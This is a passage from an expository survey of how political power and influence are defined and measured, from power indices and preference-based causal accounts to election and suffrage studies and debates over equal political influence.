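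The example shows that the indices count coalitions that would not form, but the new shares do not measure influence either. Suppose the governments' ideal points are the numbers 1 to 7, the status quo is 0, and an official who wants 7 makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, as the town manager did. He needs government 3's vote, so he proposes 6, the highest number it will accept. A small change in government 3's ideal point moves the outcome twice as far, so its influence is 2, while the other governments have an influence of 0 because small changes in their ideal points do not move the outcome. Yet governments 3, 4 and 5 have the same share in Garrett and Tsebelis's count.

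The official's position illustrates their other main objection, that the power to make proposals that are hard to amend matters at least as much as the final vote. In the committee of three, the indices would stay at 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 even if C alone could make proposals. Some studies also misstated the voting rules. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution, but Felsenthal and Machover found that nearly all the voting-power literature had treated its yes vote as necessary.

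Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, called these defects congenital and recommended modelling the moves of strategic players instead. Napel and Widgrén accepted that the indices cannot explain particular decisions, but defended their use in choosing fair voting weights, where a country's current interests should not count and may change at the next election. They also showed that one can average over unknown preferences and still take account of procedures. In their take-it-or-leave-it game, they drew everybody's ideal point at random and found an expected influence of 0.625 for the proposer and 0.15 for each of the five voters.

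Averaging still requires a choice of probabilities. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, objected that treating possible states of the world as equally likely makes the result depend on how those states are divided. Penrose and Banzhaf gave equal weight to every combination of votes, and Shapley and Shubik gave it to every order of joining. For a million voters with equal votes, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote differs by a factor of about 800 between the two choices, and nothing in the voting rule favours one over the other.

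## Preferences as the cause of outcomes: Goldman, Nagel and Barry, 1972 to 1987

Dahl compared what happens when a person acts with what happens when she doesn't, so his measure missed the influence of people whose wishes others anticipated and met. In the 1970s, some writers began comparing what happens when a person wants one thing with what happens when she wants another. In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wanted a framework for empirical questions, such as how far a power elite dominates a country, and for moral ones, such as how equality of power relates to justice.

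### Whichever outcome she wanted

Goldman defined an issue as a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. On his definition, a person has power over an issue if whichever outcome she wanted would occur. If the issue is whether a town builds a bridge, a resident has power over it if the town would build the bridge if she wanted one and would not build it if she didn't.

Both halves of the condition matter, because a resident who wants the bridge and gets it may have had nothing to do with the decision. Goldman mentioned the Stoics and Spinoza, who advised people to want whatever was going to happen anyway. Someone who followed this advice perfectly would never be disappointed but would have no power, because events would take the same course if she wanted something else.

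Goldman also thought power came in degrees, and that a person had less of it the more she had to give up to get her way. One resident might be able to stop the bridge with a phone call, while her neighbour would have to spend his savings on a lawsuit. In the extreme case, a robber demands a man's money or his life, and the man can keep his wallet only by dying. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, uses this example to show how hard it is to say what it means to get what one wants.

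Because of costs, we have to specify how strongly the person wants the outcome. The neighbour will not sue if he only mildly dislikes the bridge, so a change from mild approval to mild dislike has no effect, but a change to intense dislike stops the bridge.

Few people can settle a public issue alone, so Goldman extended the idea to groups. If the five residents vote on the bridge by majority, any three of them together have power over it. Each resident alone has a lesser degree of power, because some groups of three need that resident's vote.

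Group members can all want an outcome and still not get it, because each leaves the work to the others or fears the consequences of joining in. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, give the example of workers trying to form trade unions in the United States. The law there protects them only weakly against dismissal, and companies can afford to prolong a conflict until the workers' resources run out. The workers' influence may be small if we imagine only that they all want a union, and much larger if we also imagine them all acting on that wish.

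Goldman later defined democracy in terms of equality of power. *What Is Democracy (and What Is Its Raison D'Etre)?* (2015) treats "democratic" as a word like "tall", whose standard depends on the context. A system is democratic if it distributes political power equally enough to meet that standard.

### Preferences in the place of acts

In Braham's account of power, a person's wish leads to an action, which leads to the outcome. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Jack Nagel defined power without mentioning an action, as an actual or potential causal relation between a person's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself.

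This includes influence through anticipated reactions. Dahl's measure could not detect any such influence by the Citizens Action Commission, because Mayor Lee trimmed his plans before the commission had done anything.

In Nagel's chain, the commission members' preferences shape Lee's estimate of what they will accept, that estimate shapes his plan, and the plan becomes city policy. The members do not have to act. The order of events is no longer a problem either, because the members had their preferences before Lee started drafting.

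Bachrach and Baratz's two readings of the commission's silence differ on what Lee would have proposed if its members had favoured a much larger scheme. If he would have proposed one, the commission had influence. If he would have proposed the same plan anyway, its silence was a sign of weakness. The historical record could be identical in both cases, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as Lee's drafts or his conversations with his staff.

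Nagel measured such relations with path models, which the geneticist Sewall Wright had devised decades earlier. A path model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a coefficient on each arrow. The coefficient is the number of standard deviations the variable at the head of the arrow moves when the one at its tail moves by one standard deviation and the other direct causes stay the same. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the effect through that route, and adding the effects through all the routes gives the total effect.

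Suppose, with invented figures, that the commission's preferred level of spending affects the redevelopment budget in two ways:

| Route | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference → objections at meetings → budget | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Preference → Lee's estimate of it → budget | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.5 |

A researcher who recorded only the commission's objections would find a fifth of its influence. Suppose also that Lee is good at persuading its members, so that his preference affects theirs with a coefficient of 0.6 and affects the budget directly with a coefficient of 0.5. This raises the correlation between the commission's preference and the budget by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to 0.8, although the commission's influence is still 0.5. A path model can separate the two figures only if the researcher draws the right arrows. Someone who left out Lee's persuasion would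 conclude that the commission's influence was 0.8.

### Officials who guess

Suppose an official sets the town budget alone and wants to give one particular resident the budget she would like, but she never speaks to him about it. She wants 4 million. If she wanted 6 million instead, the budget he set would depend on how he guesses what she wants.

| Basis of the official's guess | Budget if she wants 4 million | Budget if she wants 6 million | Her influence |
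|---|---|---|---|
| He knows her well and guesses correctly | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| He notices changes in her views but always guesses 2 million too high | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| He assumes she agrees with her party, which wants 7 million | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| He relies on what she wanted ten years ago, which was 3 million | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The resident can therefore have full influence even when the official guesses her preference wrong. The official who always guesses 2 million too high never gives her the budget she wants, but his budget follows every change in her preference. The official who relies on her party is also trying to anticipate her, and Friedrich's rule would cover him. Under Nagel's definition, however, her preference does not affect him, but the preferences that determine the party's position do.

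The outdated belief shows why we must specify when a preference was held. The resident's current preference has no influence on the budget, but her preference ten years ago has an influence of 1, because the official would have remembered a different figure if she had wanted one then. She may therefore have caused a budget that she no longer wants.

The official who guesses correctly is the hardest case when he does so purely out of kindness. The resident has an influence of 1, yet she could do nothing if he stopped caring what she wanted. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge 2018) describes a similar case. A boss can make her employees work overtime because they fear she will fire them, but her firings take effect only because her colleagues are fond of her and cannot bear to see her sad. Menge accepts that she has an ability to affect her employees. She would lose this ability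 if she became less lovable, though, so he doubts that it helps to explain the power of bosses in general.

One way to account for this fragility is to vary the official as well as the resident's preference. If one in four of the people who might hold the office would be as kind, and the others would ignore her, her influence averages 0.25. Her influence over this year's budget is still 1, but the average is a better guide to how much influence she can rely on.

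### Barry on luck and success

In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Success is the probability of getting what you want if you try, so it is the sum of luck and decisiveness.

In the committee where A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, a proposal needs 51 votes. If not trying counts as abstaining, and A and C each want the proposal with probability one half, independently of each other, then B's figures depend on how often B agrees with A.

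| B's wishes | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of A's | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Always the same as A's | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always the opposite of A's | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

If B always agrees with A, abstaining leaves B disappointed only when A and B want the proposal and C does not, which happens a quarter of the time. Voting prevents this, so B's decisiveness is 1/4. If B always disagrees with A, B gets the desired result only when A wants the proposal and C does not, whether or not B votes, so B's decisiveness is 0. If all three preferences are independent, B's decisiveness is 1/8, half the Penrose-Banzhaf value of 1/4. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so voting helps B only when B wants the proposal to pass.

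B has 49 votes in every row, and Barry did not think B's power changed. He measured a person's power by how much opposition she could overcome, meaning the range of other people's unfavourable preferences within which she would still be decisive. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the distinction between power and luck with countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

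Barry's definition of luck covers both a resident who happens to share the official's tastes and a resident whom the official is careful to please, since both get what they want without trying. Nagel's definition separates them, because if they came to want a different budget, only the second resident would get it.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who built on Barry's work, applied the idea of luck to whole groups. He called capitalists "systematically lucky" because electoral competition keeps governments from moving towards socialism, so capitalists get what they want without having to act. He added that politicians may also fear intervention by businessmen, and that capitalists have power as well as luck if they could respond to challenges to their interests.

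Lukes and Haglund reply that chance cannot plausibly explain why outcomes keep matching the same group's interests. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave. They add that Scandinavian countries with Social Democratic histories distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. In their view, attributing capitalists' success to luck takes these choices out of politics.

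The preference test can settle part of this dispute. If governments would raise taxes on profits once business owners came to favour it, the owners influence tax policy even if they never lobby. If taxes would stay low anyway because voters wanted them low, the owners are lucky. Lukes and Haglund's account of investment gives a reason to expect some influence, but it is incomplete because competition may force a firm to invest wherever returns are highest, whatever its owner thinks about taxes. The Scandinavian comparison shows that institutions matter, but not how far policy would move if owners changed their minds.

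Lukes and Haglund also reject Dowding's assumption that people exercise power only deliberately, since investors can put people out of work without knowing they exist. Nagel's definition does not require intention, but it does refer to a preference about the outcome. An investor who has never heard of these people has no preference about their jobs. However, the definition also includes potential causal relations, so she still has influence over them if having such a preference would lead her to invest elsewhere and the jobs would then survive.

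### Wants that other people have shaped

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that people can exercise power over others by shaping what they want. When this succeeds, the people under their power don't resist and may get exactly what they ask for. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, where Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for struggling small farmers. The very rich benefited by far the most, and farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed.

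This is a serious objection to measuring influence by preferences. Suppose a town manager who has no vote wants a budget of 9 million and writes the only local newsletter. Without it, the five residents would want 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 million. The newsletter moves each of them halfway towards the manager's figure, so they want 5.5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9 million, and the median vote gives a budget of 7 million instead of 5 million. If all five wanted a million more, the budget would rise by a million, so their joint influence is still 1.

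The best answer is to extend the causal model backwards, from the manager's preference through the newsletter and the residents' preferences to the budget. If the manager had wanted 5 million, the newsletter would have left the median, and so the budget, at 5 million. Lowering his preference by 4 million lowers the budget by 2 million, so his influence is 0.5. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, likewise counts leading someone to form new desires as a way of exercising power.

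The same model gives a different figure for the residents' influence if we change the preferences they had before they read the newsletter. If all five had originally wanted a million more, the budget would have risen by only half a million, so their influence by this measure is 0.5. Which figure to use depends on which preferences we regard as the residents' own. Lukes and Haglund think it is hard to know when a person's wants are genuinely hers and to measure how far they are not, and they criticise economists for avoiding the problem by calling every want a preference. The formula does not solve this problem, because everybody's views come partly from other people and the researcher still has to decide which of these sources to treat as interference.

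Preferences can also adapt to circumstances without anybody shaping them. In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A resident may stop wanting a swimming pool because the town will never build one. She is then content with the outcome, but the preference test correctly shows that she has no influence over it, because she still would not get a pool if she came to want one again. A measure of how well outcomes match people's preferences would improve when she stopped wanting the pool.

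### Abilities that people do not use

Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), argued that power is an ability and that a person can have it without ever using it. He called confusing power with its use the "exercise fallacy". In a chapter, Braham and Manfred Holler compare power to the solubility of salt. A grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the US Congress can override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything.

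The fallacy is a problem for Dahl's method in New Haven, which counted the policies people had actually initiated or vetoed. It is also a problem for Nagel's definition if we count only actual causation, because a resident who could stop the bridge with a phone call but does not care about it has no preference that could cause anything.

Partly to avoid the fallacy, Braham and Holler leave a person's own preferences out of the measure of her power. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can either read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He would never choose the opera, but he is still able to watch it. They direct this argument at measures based on what players would rationally do. Napel and Widgrén had considered a player who can offer either of two others a tiny share of a prize, and had concluded that those two are more or less powerless, because each would accept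 the offer rather than get nothing. Braham and Holler respond that each could still refuse, however unlikely that is.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to sensitivity to preferences, which concerns what would happen if a person's wishes changed. If Crusoe came to want the opera, he would watch it, so the outcome depends entirely on what he wants. The same is true of the indifferent resident and the bridge. An account based on ability and one based on preferences give different results when a person cannot form the relevant preference. Braham and Holler discuss someone whose phobia makes him unable to choose an action, and conclude that the action is no longer among his options. Someone measuring sensitivity has to decide whether to consider a preference that the person could never have.

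A change in someone's preferences can also affect the outcome without changing what she can do, when other people respond to what they believe she wants. In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén argue that a player's power cannot lie only in the strategies available to her, because strategic behaviour depends on everybody's known or suspected preferences. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, for example, the manager changes his proposal if he knows that the resident's preference has changed, although she can still only accept or refuse. Holler and Nurmi (2005), in *Power, Outcomes and Preferences*, described the relationship between power and preferences as still under discussion.

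Those who see power as an ability can still count many cases of anticipated reactions as power. Lee deferred to the commission partly because its members could have opposed him in public, so their influence rested on something they were able to do. The resident with the kind official has no such ability. Neither does a baby whose parents plan the household around its expected wishes, although the parents would change their plans if those wishes changed. If we call people like the resident and the baby powerful, we lose the difference between people who can make others respond and people whom others choose to please. Gilabert keeps that difference by requiring that a person be able to determine the outcome voluntarily.

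On the other hand, the outcome for New Haven is the same whether the commission defeats a plan or Lee drops it because he expects a defeat. A measure that counted only defeats would show the commission's influence shrinking as Lee became better at predicting defeats. The requirement of voluntary control is also hard to apply when people do not know that others are deferring to them. The commission's members might have been able to block a plan but never learned that Lee had dropped it because of them.

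Morriss observed that people have different reasons for wanting to know who has power, such as planning their own actions, assigning responsibility or judging a society. Nobody could reasonably blame the members for the loss of a plan they had never heard of, but a historian explaining why New Haven had not built it would still have to mention what they wanted.

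## Tests that use real shifts in whose preferences count, 1983 to 2015

To apply Nagel's definition to New Haven, a researcher would have to change what the Citizens Action Commission wanted and see whether Mayor Lee's plans changed in response. Researchers can't do that, but elections and new laws sometimes produce similar changes. An election can put a person with different preferences into an office whose powers stay the same. A suffrage law makes some people's preferences count for the first time without changing what anyone wants.

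### A Senate subcommittee changes its members

In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, brought antitrust suits against the largest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people in Washington thought Congress had lost control of the agency. Congress seldom held hearings on regulators and gave little attention to their budgets and appointments.

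In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied that an obedient agency would also face few hearings. Congressional committees can reward agencies through their budgets, influence who runs them and punish them with public investigations. An agency that knows this will try to please its committee, which then rarely needs to investigate it. This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. A lack of hearings is therefore consistent with either full control or no control.

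Weingast and Moran asked whether the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) choice of cases followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores legislators from 0 to 100 on their votes. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. From 1964 to 1976, when the subcommittee's average rating was higher, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share fell under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. They presented the evidence at greater length in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983).

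After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had sat on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell from 46 to 38. The Senate held hostile hearings in September 1979, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran interpret this as the new members reversing their predecessors' policy. The FTC could not adjust at once because it had many proceedings under way, and its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee under the old leadership. Simon had recommended studying such periods of adjustment.

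The statistical estimates stop in 1976, however, so they do not cover the turnover. For later years, Weingast and Moran predict that Truth in Lending cases will fall drastically. The clash of 1979 shows that the new subcommittee could punish the FTC, but not that the FTC's earlier cases had followed the old subcommittee's wishes. The consumer movement might have changed the views of both senators and commissioners, just as the flood forecast swayed both the residents and the expert.

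Terry Moe (1987), a political scientist, objected to the reasoning as well as the data. He argued that theories of congressional dominance assume that Congress controls agencies and then illustrate how it might do so, which shows only that control is possible. He also thought that they gave too much weight to Congress and too little to other institutions that influence agencies. The president nominates the FTC's commissioners, so if a model leaves him out, his influence will look like the subcommittee's whenever the two want the same thing. The years from 1977 to 1979 would allow a better test, because the subcommittee moved sharply to the right while Jimmy Carter was president throughout.

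### Close elections to the House of Representatives

Voters can influence legislators in advance, as the subcommittee may have influenced the FTC, or replace them. In Anthony Downs's 1957 model, voters influence policy only because candidates anticipate their votes. Two candidates who care only about winning both adopt the median voter's position, so policy is the same whichever of them wins. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that this can fail if candidates have policy preferences of their own and voters do not believe their promises. The winner then carries out the policy she prefers, and voters can only choose between two fixed positions.

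Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, set out to measure how much the votes of US House members reflect voters constraining candidates, and how much they reflect voters only choosing between candidates' fixed positions. They used changes in how secure a party is in a district, because no reliable measure of members' private preferences exists to compare with their votes. If voters constrain candidates, a candidate who is likely to win can follow her own views, while one who is likely to lose has to compromise. If voters only choose between fixed positions, a candidate's chances of winning should not affect how she votes in office.

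Their design starts from a thought experiment. Suppose a coin toss had decided every House race in 1992. The districts that went to Democrats and those that went to Republicans would then be alike on average, in their voters as well as their candidates. In 1994 the party holding each seat would have an advantage, and this advantage would be a matter of luck. Any systematic difference between the two groups of districts in the votes cast by their representatives in 1995 and 1996 would therefore be an effect of the coin toss. It would consist of two parts:

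total effect = (gap between the parties × change in the chance of winning) + change in candidates' positions

Lee and colleagues call the product in brackets the "elect" component, because it comes from changing which party wins, and the remainder the "affect" component. In place of a coin, they used elections in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent of the vote, assuming that luck decides such races. This gave them 915 cases between 1946 and 1995, for which they again measured voting records with ADA ratings.

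| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gap in ratings between Democrats and Republicans who had just won narrowly | 47.6 |
| Increase in a party's chance of winning the next election if it holds the seat | 0.48 |
| Elect component (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 |
| Total effect on ratings in the next Congress | 21.2 |
| Affect component (21.2 − 22.8) | −1.6 |

The affect component has a standard error of 2.0, so the data are consistent with a true value of zero and hard to square with one above about 2 points on the 100-point scale. Lee and colleagues got similar results in every decade, with ratings from a dozen other interest groups, and with a score based on all recorded votes. They also removed the districts where the first result had decided which party won the next election. In the remaining districts, the ratings were almost the same whichever party had won the first election.

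A voter who breaks an exact tie in such a district therefore moves its rating by about 48 points in the next two years and, on average, by about 21 points in the two years after that. This effect is large, but it comes from choosing between two candidates whose positions she has not changed.

The result is weaker evidence about the influence of voters as a group. The districts on either side of 50 percent contain similar voters, so the comparison varies how safe a seat is but not, for the most part, what voters prefer. If everybody in a district became more left-wing, both parties might nominate different candidates. Lee and colleagues take candidates' preferences as given, and note that primary elections might make each nominee represent the median voter of her party. They also measure how one member votes, which may have no effect on what the House passes.

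Jones and Walsh, in *How Do Voters Matter?* (2016), studied something closer to a change in voters' preferences. After each census, states redraw their congressional districts, which replaces some of a representative's voters with others. Using the redrawing in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, they found that a larger share of Democrats in a district leads to more left-wing votes in Congress, partly because a Democrat is more likely to win and partly because the make-up of a district affects how individual representatives vote.

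This finding conflicts with the theory that Lee and colleagues tested, in which additional Democratic voters and the advantage of holding the seat matter only as sources of electoral strength. Both sets of estimates can be right if representatives respond to who their voters are but not to how safe their seats are. For example, a representative might learn what people want from the constituents who write to her.

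### Whether luck decides close elections

The coin-toss comparison works only if narrow winners and losers are otherwise alike. Lee and colleagues found that districts on either side of 50 percent were similar in income, education, region and most other respects. Ratings in the Congress before the close election differed by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 5.6. The difference is statistically insignificant, but the estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring. We would expect a gap of that size if Democrats had already held the seat about 7 percentage points more often in districts they narrowly won than in those they narrowly lost.

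Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, found that narrow winners of U.S. House elections from 1942 to 2008 had more money and experience than their opponents, were more often incumbents, and were usually the candidates the *Congressional Quarterly* had expected to win. These differences were larger in the closest races. Other political scientists later looked for this pattern in American state and local elections and in nine other countries and did not find it, which suggests that it may be a chance feature of the House data.

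Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012, and got the same results. The original finding is therefore unlikely to depend on the width of the 48 to 52 percent band or on the choice of curve. The replication would still have any bias that comes from which candidates win close races, because it relies on the same comparison.

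### Changing the weight of preferences

A close election changes whose preferences control a seat, whereas extending the vote changes the weight of the new voters' preferences, meaning how far the decision rule lets those preferences move the outcome. In the town budget example, suppose only the residents who want 2, 4 and 5 million can vote, so the budget is the median, 4 million. If the town then gives the vote to the residents who want 7 and 9 million, the budget rises to 5 million, even though all five residents want what they wanted before.

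If the two new voters had wanted 4 million, the budget the town already had, the votes would have been 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5 and the budget would have stayed at 4 million. The extra million therefore depends on what the new voters want, so the change is still evidence of their influence. The same reasoning applies whenever adding voters who are content with a policy would leave it unchanged. In those cases, if the policy changes after new people get the vote, their preferences now have some influence over it.

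If the policy stays the same, the new voters may still have influence, because they may want the same things as everybody else. To measure their influence from the size of a policy change, we also need to know how far their preferences were from the existing policy. Suppose the town sets its budget by averaging the votes. The budget then rises from 3.67 to 5.4 million, an increase of 1.73 million. The new voters want 8 million on average, which is 4.33 million above the old budget. Dividing 1.73 by 4.33 gives 0.4, the joint influence of two voters out of five.

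Under the median rule, getting the vote can also have a different effect from a small change in preferences. The two new voters raised the budget by a million when they got the vote, but the budget would not rise further if they came to want more, because both already want more than the median voter.

### Women's suffrage and child survival

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave it to most women who still lacked it. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) compared the dates of these laws with sudden breaks in each state's trends in legislators' votes, public spending and deaths.

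Legislators' behaviour shifted immediately after a suffrage law, and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for large campaigns in which health workers went door to door teaching hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The decline came only from infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent, whereas a general improvement in living standards would probably have reduced other causes of death as well.

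To conclude that women's preferences caused the change, we need evidence that women wanted something different from men. Miller argues that women's choices put more emphasis on child welfare, and surveys and experiments in other periods and countries support this. We also need to rule out other causes. Women's organisations were leading the hygiene campaigns before many states changed their laws, so their growing strength in a state might have led it both to extend the vote and to spend more on health. Such slow growth would not produce a sudden break in the trend, but a political upheaval that brought in several reforms at once could.

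Because the shift was immediate, women had little time to vote legislators out, which suggests that legislators moved in advance to please their new voters. Lee and colleagues found no such adjustment in the postwar House. However, doubling the potential electorate is a far larger change than giving one party the advantage of holding a seat, and it made clear to legislators that many of their voters now had different priorities.

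### Electronic voting in Brazil

People who could barely read had trouble filling out Brazil's paper ballots, and officials discarded many ballots as blank or invalid. In the 1998 election, municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic machines with visual aids, and smaller ones kept paper. All municipalities had machines by 2002. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above the threshold with those just below it. The machines greatly reduced the number of uncounted votes, mainly among less educated people. Fujiwara's 2010 draft estimated the effect at 11 percent of the electorate. Zucco and Nicolau (2016) used the same kind of comparison and also found that the machines led to more valid votes.

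These people already had the legal right to vote, so the reform gave weight to preferences that had gone uncounted under the old ballots.

Fujiwara had to compare whole states to find the effect on policy, because state governments make the spending decisions. He used the two stages in which each state received its machines. Suppose 80 percent of voters in one state lived in large municipalities, and 30 percent in another. The first state would have received most of its machines in 1998, and the second in 2002. If counting more poor people's votes raises health spending, spending should rise faster in the first state between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and faster in the second between 1998 and 2002. A lasting difference between the states, such as faster economic growth in the more urban one, would instead favour the same state in both periods.

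The changes followed this pattern. State governments shifted spending towards health care, which particularly benefits the poor in Brazil. Mothers made more prenatal visits, and fewer babies had a low birth weight. Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017) puts the rise in health spending at a third. The 2010 draft also reports that the machines increased the number of state legislators with little education, so at least some of the effect probably came from electing different people.

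Besides making more votes count, the machines also affected fraud. According to *Free or fair elections?*, another study of their introduction, they stopped officials from adding votes to the tally sheets after the polls had closed, but made it more attractive for people to vote illegally more than once. The change in spending is therefore weaker evidence of the new voters' influence. Politicians who could no longer rely on fraudulent tallies might have spent more on health to win over people whose votes had always counted. In that case, spending would have risen even if the newly counted voters had been content with the old policy.

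## Impact, influence and the ideal of an equal say, 1987 to 2023

Women's suffrage and Brazil's voting machines gave weight to preferences that had counted for little or nothing. Even if neither reform had improved any child's health, someone could defend both on the ground that every citizen should have an equal say. In "What Is Equality? Part 4" (1987), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what citizens must have in equal amounts to have an equal say.

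### Dworkin on impact and influence

Dworkin restated his answer in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990). We can compare a private citizen's political power with that of other private citizens or with that of officials. If we compare private citizens only with one another, a totalitarian dictatorship gives them equal power, because none of them has any. If we also compare them with officials, no representative government seems able to provide equal power, because it can't give every voter as much power over national affairs as a junior member of Congress.

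Dworkin tried to solve this problem by distinguishing impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own, by voting for or choosing one decision rather than another. Her influence also includes the difference she makes by leading other people to believe, vote or choose as she does. A resident who raises the town budget only by persuading the median voter to want a larger one has influence but no impact.

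Private citizens can have equal impact if each has one vote and every district has the same number of voters per representative. Dworkin thought this was too weak a requirement. If a censor forbids one man to publish his views but not his neighbour, their votes still count the same, as do those of a newspaper owner and someone too poor to buy a copy. People who believe that democracy requires free speech as well as votes must therefore care about more than impact.

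Citizens and officials cannot have equal impact, since a senator votes on bills and his constituents do not. But Dworkin described a way for them to have roughly equal influence. Suppose a senator votes for a tax cut if and only if he believes most of his constituents want one, and frequent elections and cheap recall procedures keep him to this. If we then learn that the senator himself wants a tax cut, we have no more reason to expect him to vote for one than if we had learned the same about any other constituent.

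This resembles the sensitivity formula, except that Dworkin considers how the probability of an outcome changes when we learn someone's preference, while the formula measures how the outcome changes when we change that preference. Under Dworkin's wording, but not under the formula, a teenager who is too young to vote but reads the same newspapers as the senator's constituents would have some influence, because her wish for a tax cut is evidence that they want one too.

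### Dworkin's case against equal influence

Dworkin found that equal influence was possible but argued that it was not worth seeking. Equal influence between citizens and officials would require officials to do whatever most of their constituents wished. That might suit a choice between a baseball stadium and an ice hockey rink, where the right answer depends on which one people would use more. But whether capital punishment is right does not depend on how many people approve of it. Dworkin thought we want officials to lead opinion on issues of that kind.

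Equal influence among private citizens looks more attractive, mainly because rich people, such as the Rockefeller in Dworkin's example, have so much influence. We might object that nobody should have so much more influence than other people, whatever its source, or that nobody should be so rich. On the second view, political influence is an especially bad result of unjust wealth because it helps the rich keep and multiply their advantages.

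To separate these objections, Dworkin imagined a society that has distributed wealth fairly but where some people still have more influence than others, because they have spent more of their money on campaigns, studied politics, or lived so admirably that others trust their advice. If the real objection is to unequal influence as such, this society has a defect that it should try to remove. Dworkin saw no such defect, so he concluded that the objection to a Rockefeller must concern the wealth. He reasoned the same way about women, whose lack of power he blamed on economic injustice, stereotypes and prejudice.

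Dworkin also thought the ideal of equal influence would spoil political life. A campaigner who wants no more than her share of influence has to stop once she has persuaded enough people to reach that share, even if she is trying to repeal a law she thinks is unjust. Dworkin called campaigning under such a limit "only a pointless minuet of deference".

### Brighouse on available influence

Harry Brighouse, a political philosopher, replied in "Egalitarianism and Equal Availability of Political Influence" (1996) that justice requires citizens to have equal influence available to them, whether or not they use it. On this view, a resident who prefers gardening to politics has no complaint about a neighbour who attends every council meeting, as long as the resident could have had the same effect with the same effort. A town can make influence more equally available by limiting campaign spending,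 without requiring anyone to hold back in an argument.

Goldman's point about cost and strength of preference applies here. To measure the influence available to the gardener, we have to imagine that she cares a great deal about the budget and compare the result with what would happen if her neighbour cared as much. Influence is not equally available to them if she must give up a month's wages to achieve what her neighbour can achieve by giving up an afternoon.

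Brighouse's standard permits most of the inequalities in Dworkin's imaginary society. People who spent more of their equal incomes on campaigns, or who studied politics, used opportunities that others had too. The admired citizen is a harder case, because others may trust her for talents they could never have acquired. A town could equalise influence in her case only by restricting whom people listen to, and Dworkin's objection to that still holds.

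Equal availability of influence may also leave citizens less informed. Suppose a town allows each resident one leaflet before a vote on the budget. If it allowed ten, some residents would print all ten and others none, but voters would have more arguments to consider. Estlund, in *Political Quality*, accepts substantive inequalities of political input for the sake of more input overall, because he thinks egalitarians neglect the justice of the resulting decisions. His argument is persuasive only if the extra input is informative. If the residents who print the most leaflets all want the same thing, voters may learn little and still be swayed towards their view.

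### Kolodny on tiny shares

In a large democracy, an equal share of influence is very small. Even if every vote is a fair coin toss, one voter among a million casts the deciding vote in only about one election in 1,250. It is hard to see why anyone should care whether such small shares are equal.

In "Rule Over None II" (2014), the second of two articles, the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, realising a kind of self-government, or providing valuable civic activities. One vote among millions hardly helps a person to get her way or govern her own life, which is a difficulty for all these defences. What matters, in his view, is that no citizen has more influence than another. Suppose a city of a million gives one resident ten votes. Her neighbours' chances of deciding an election barely change, but they can object that the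 city has placed her above them. Kolodny values democracy because it helps people to live as social equals, with nobody above or below anybody else.

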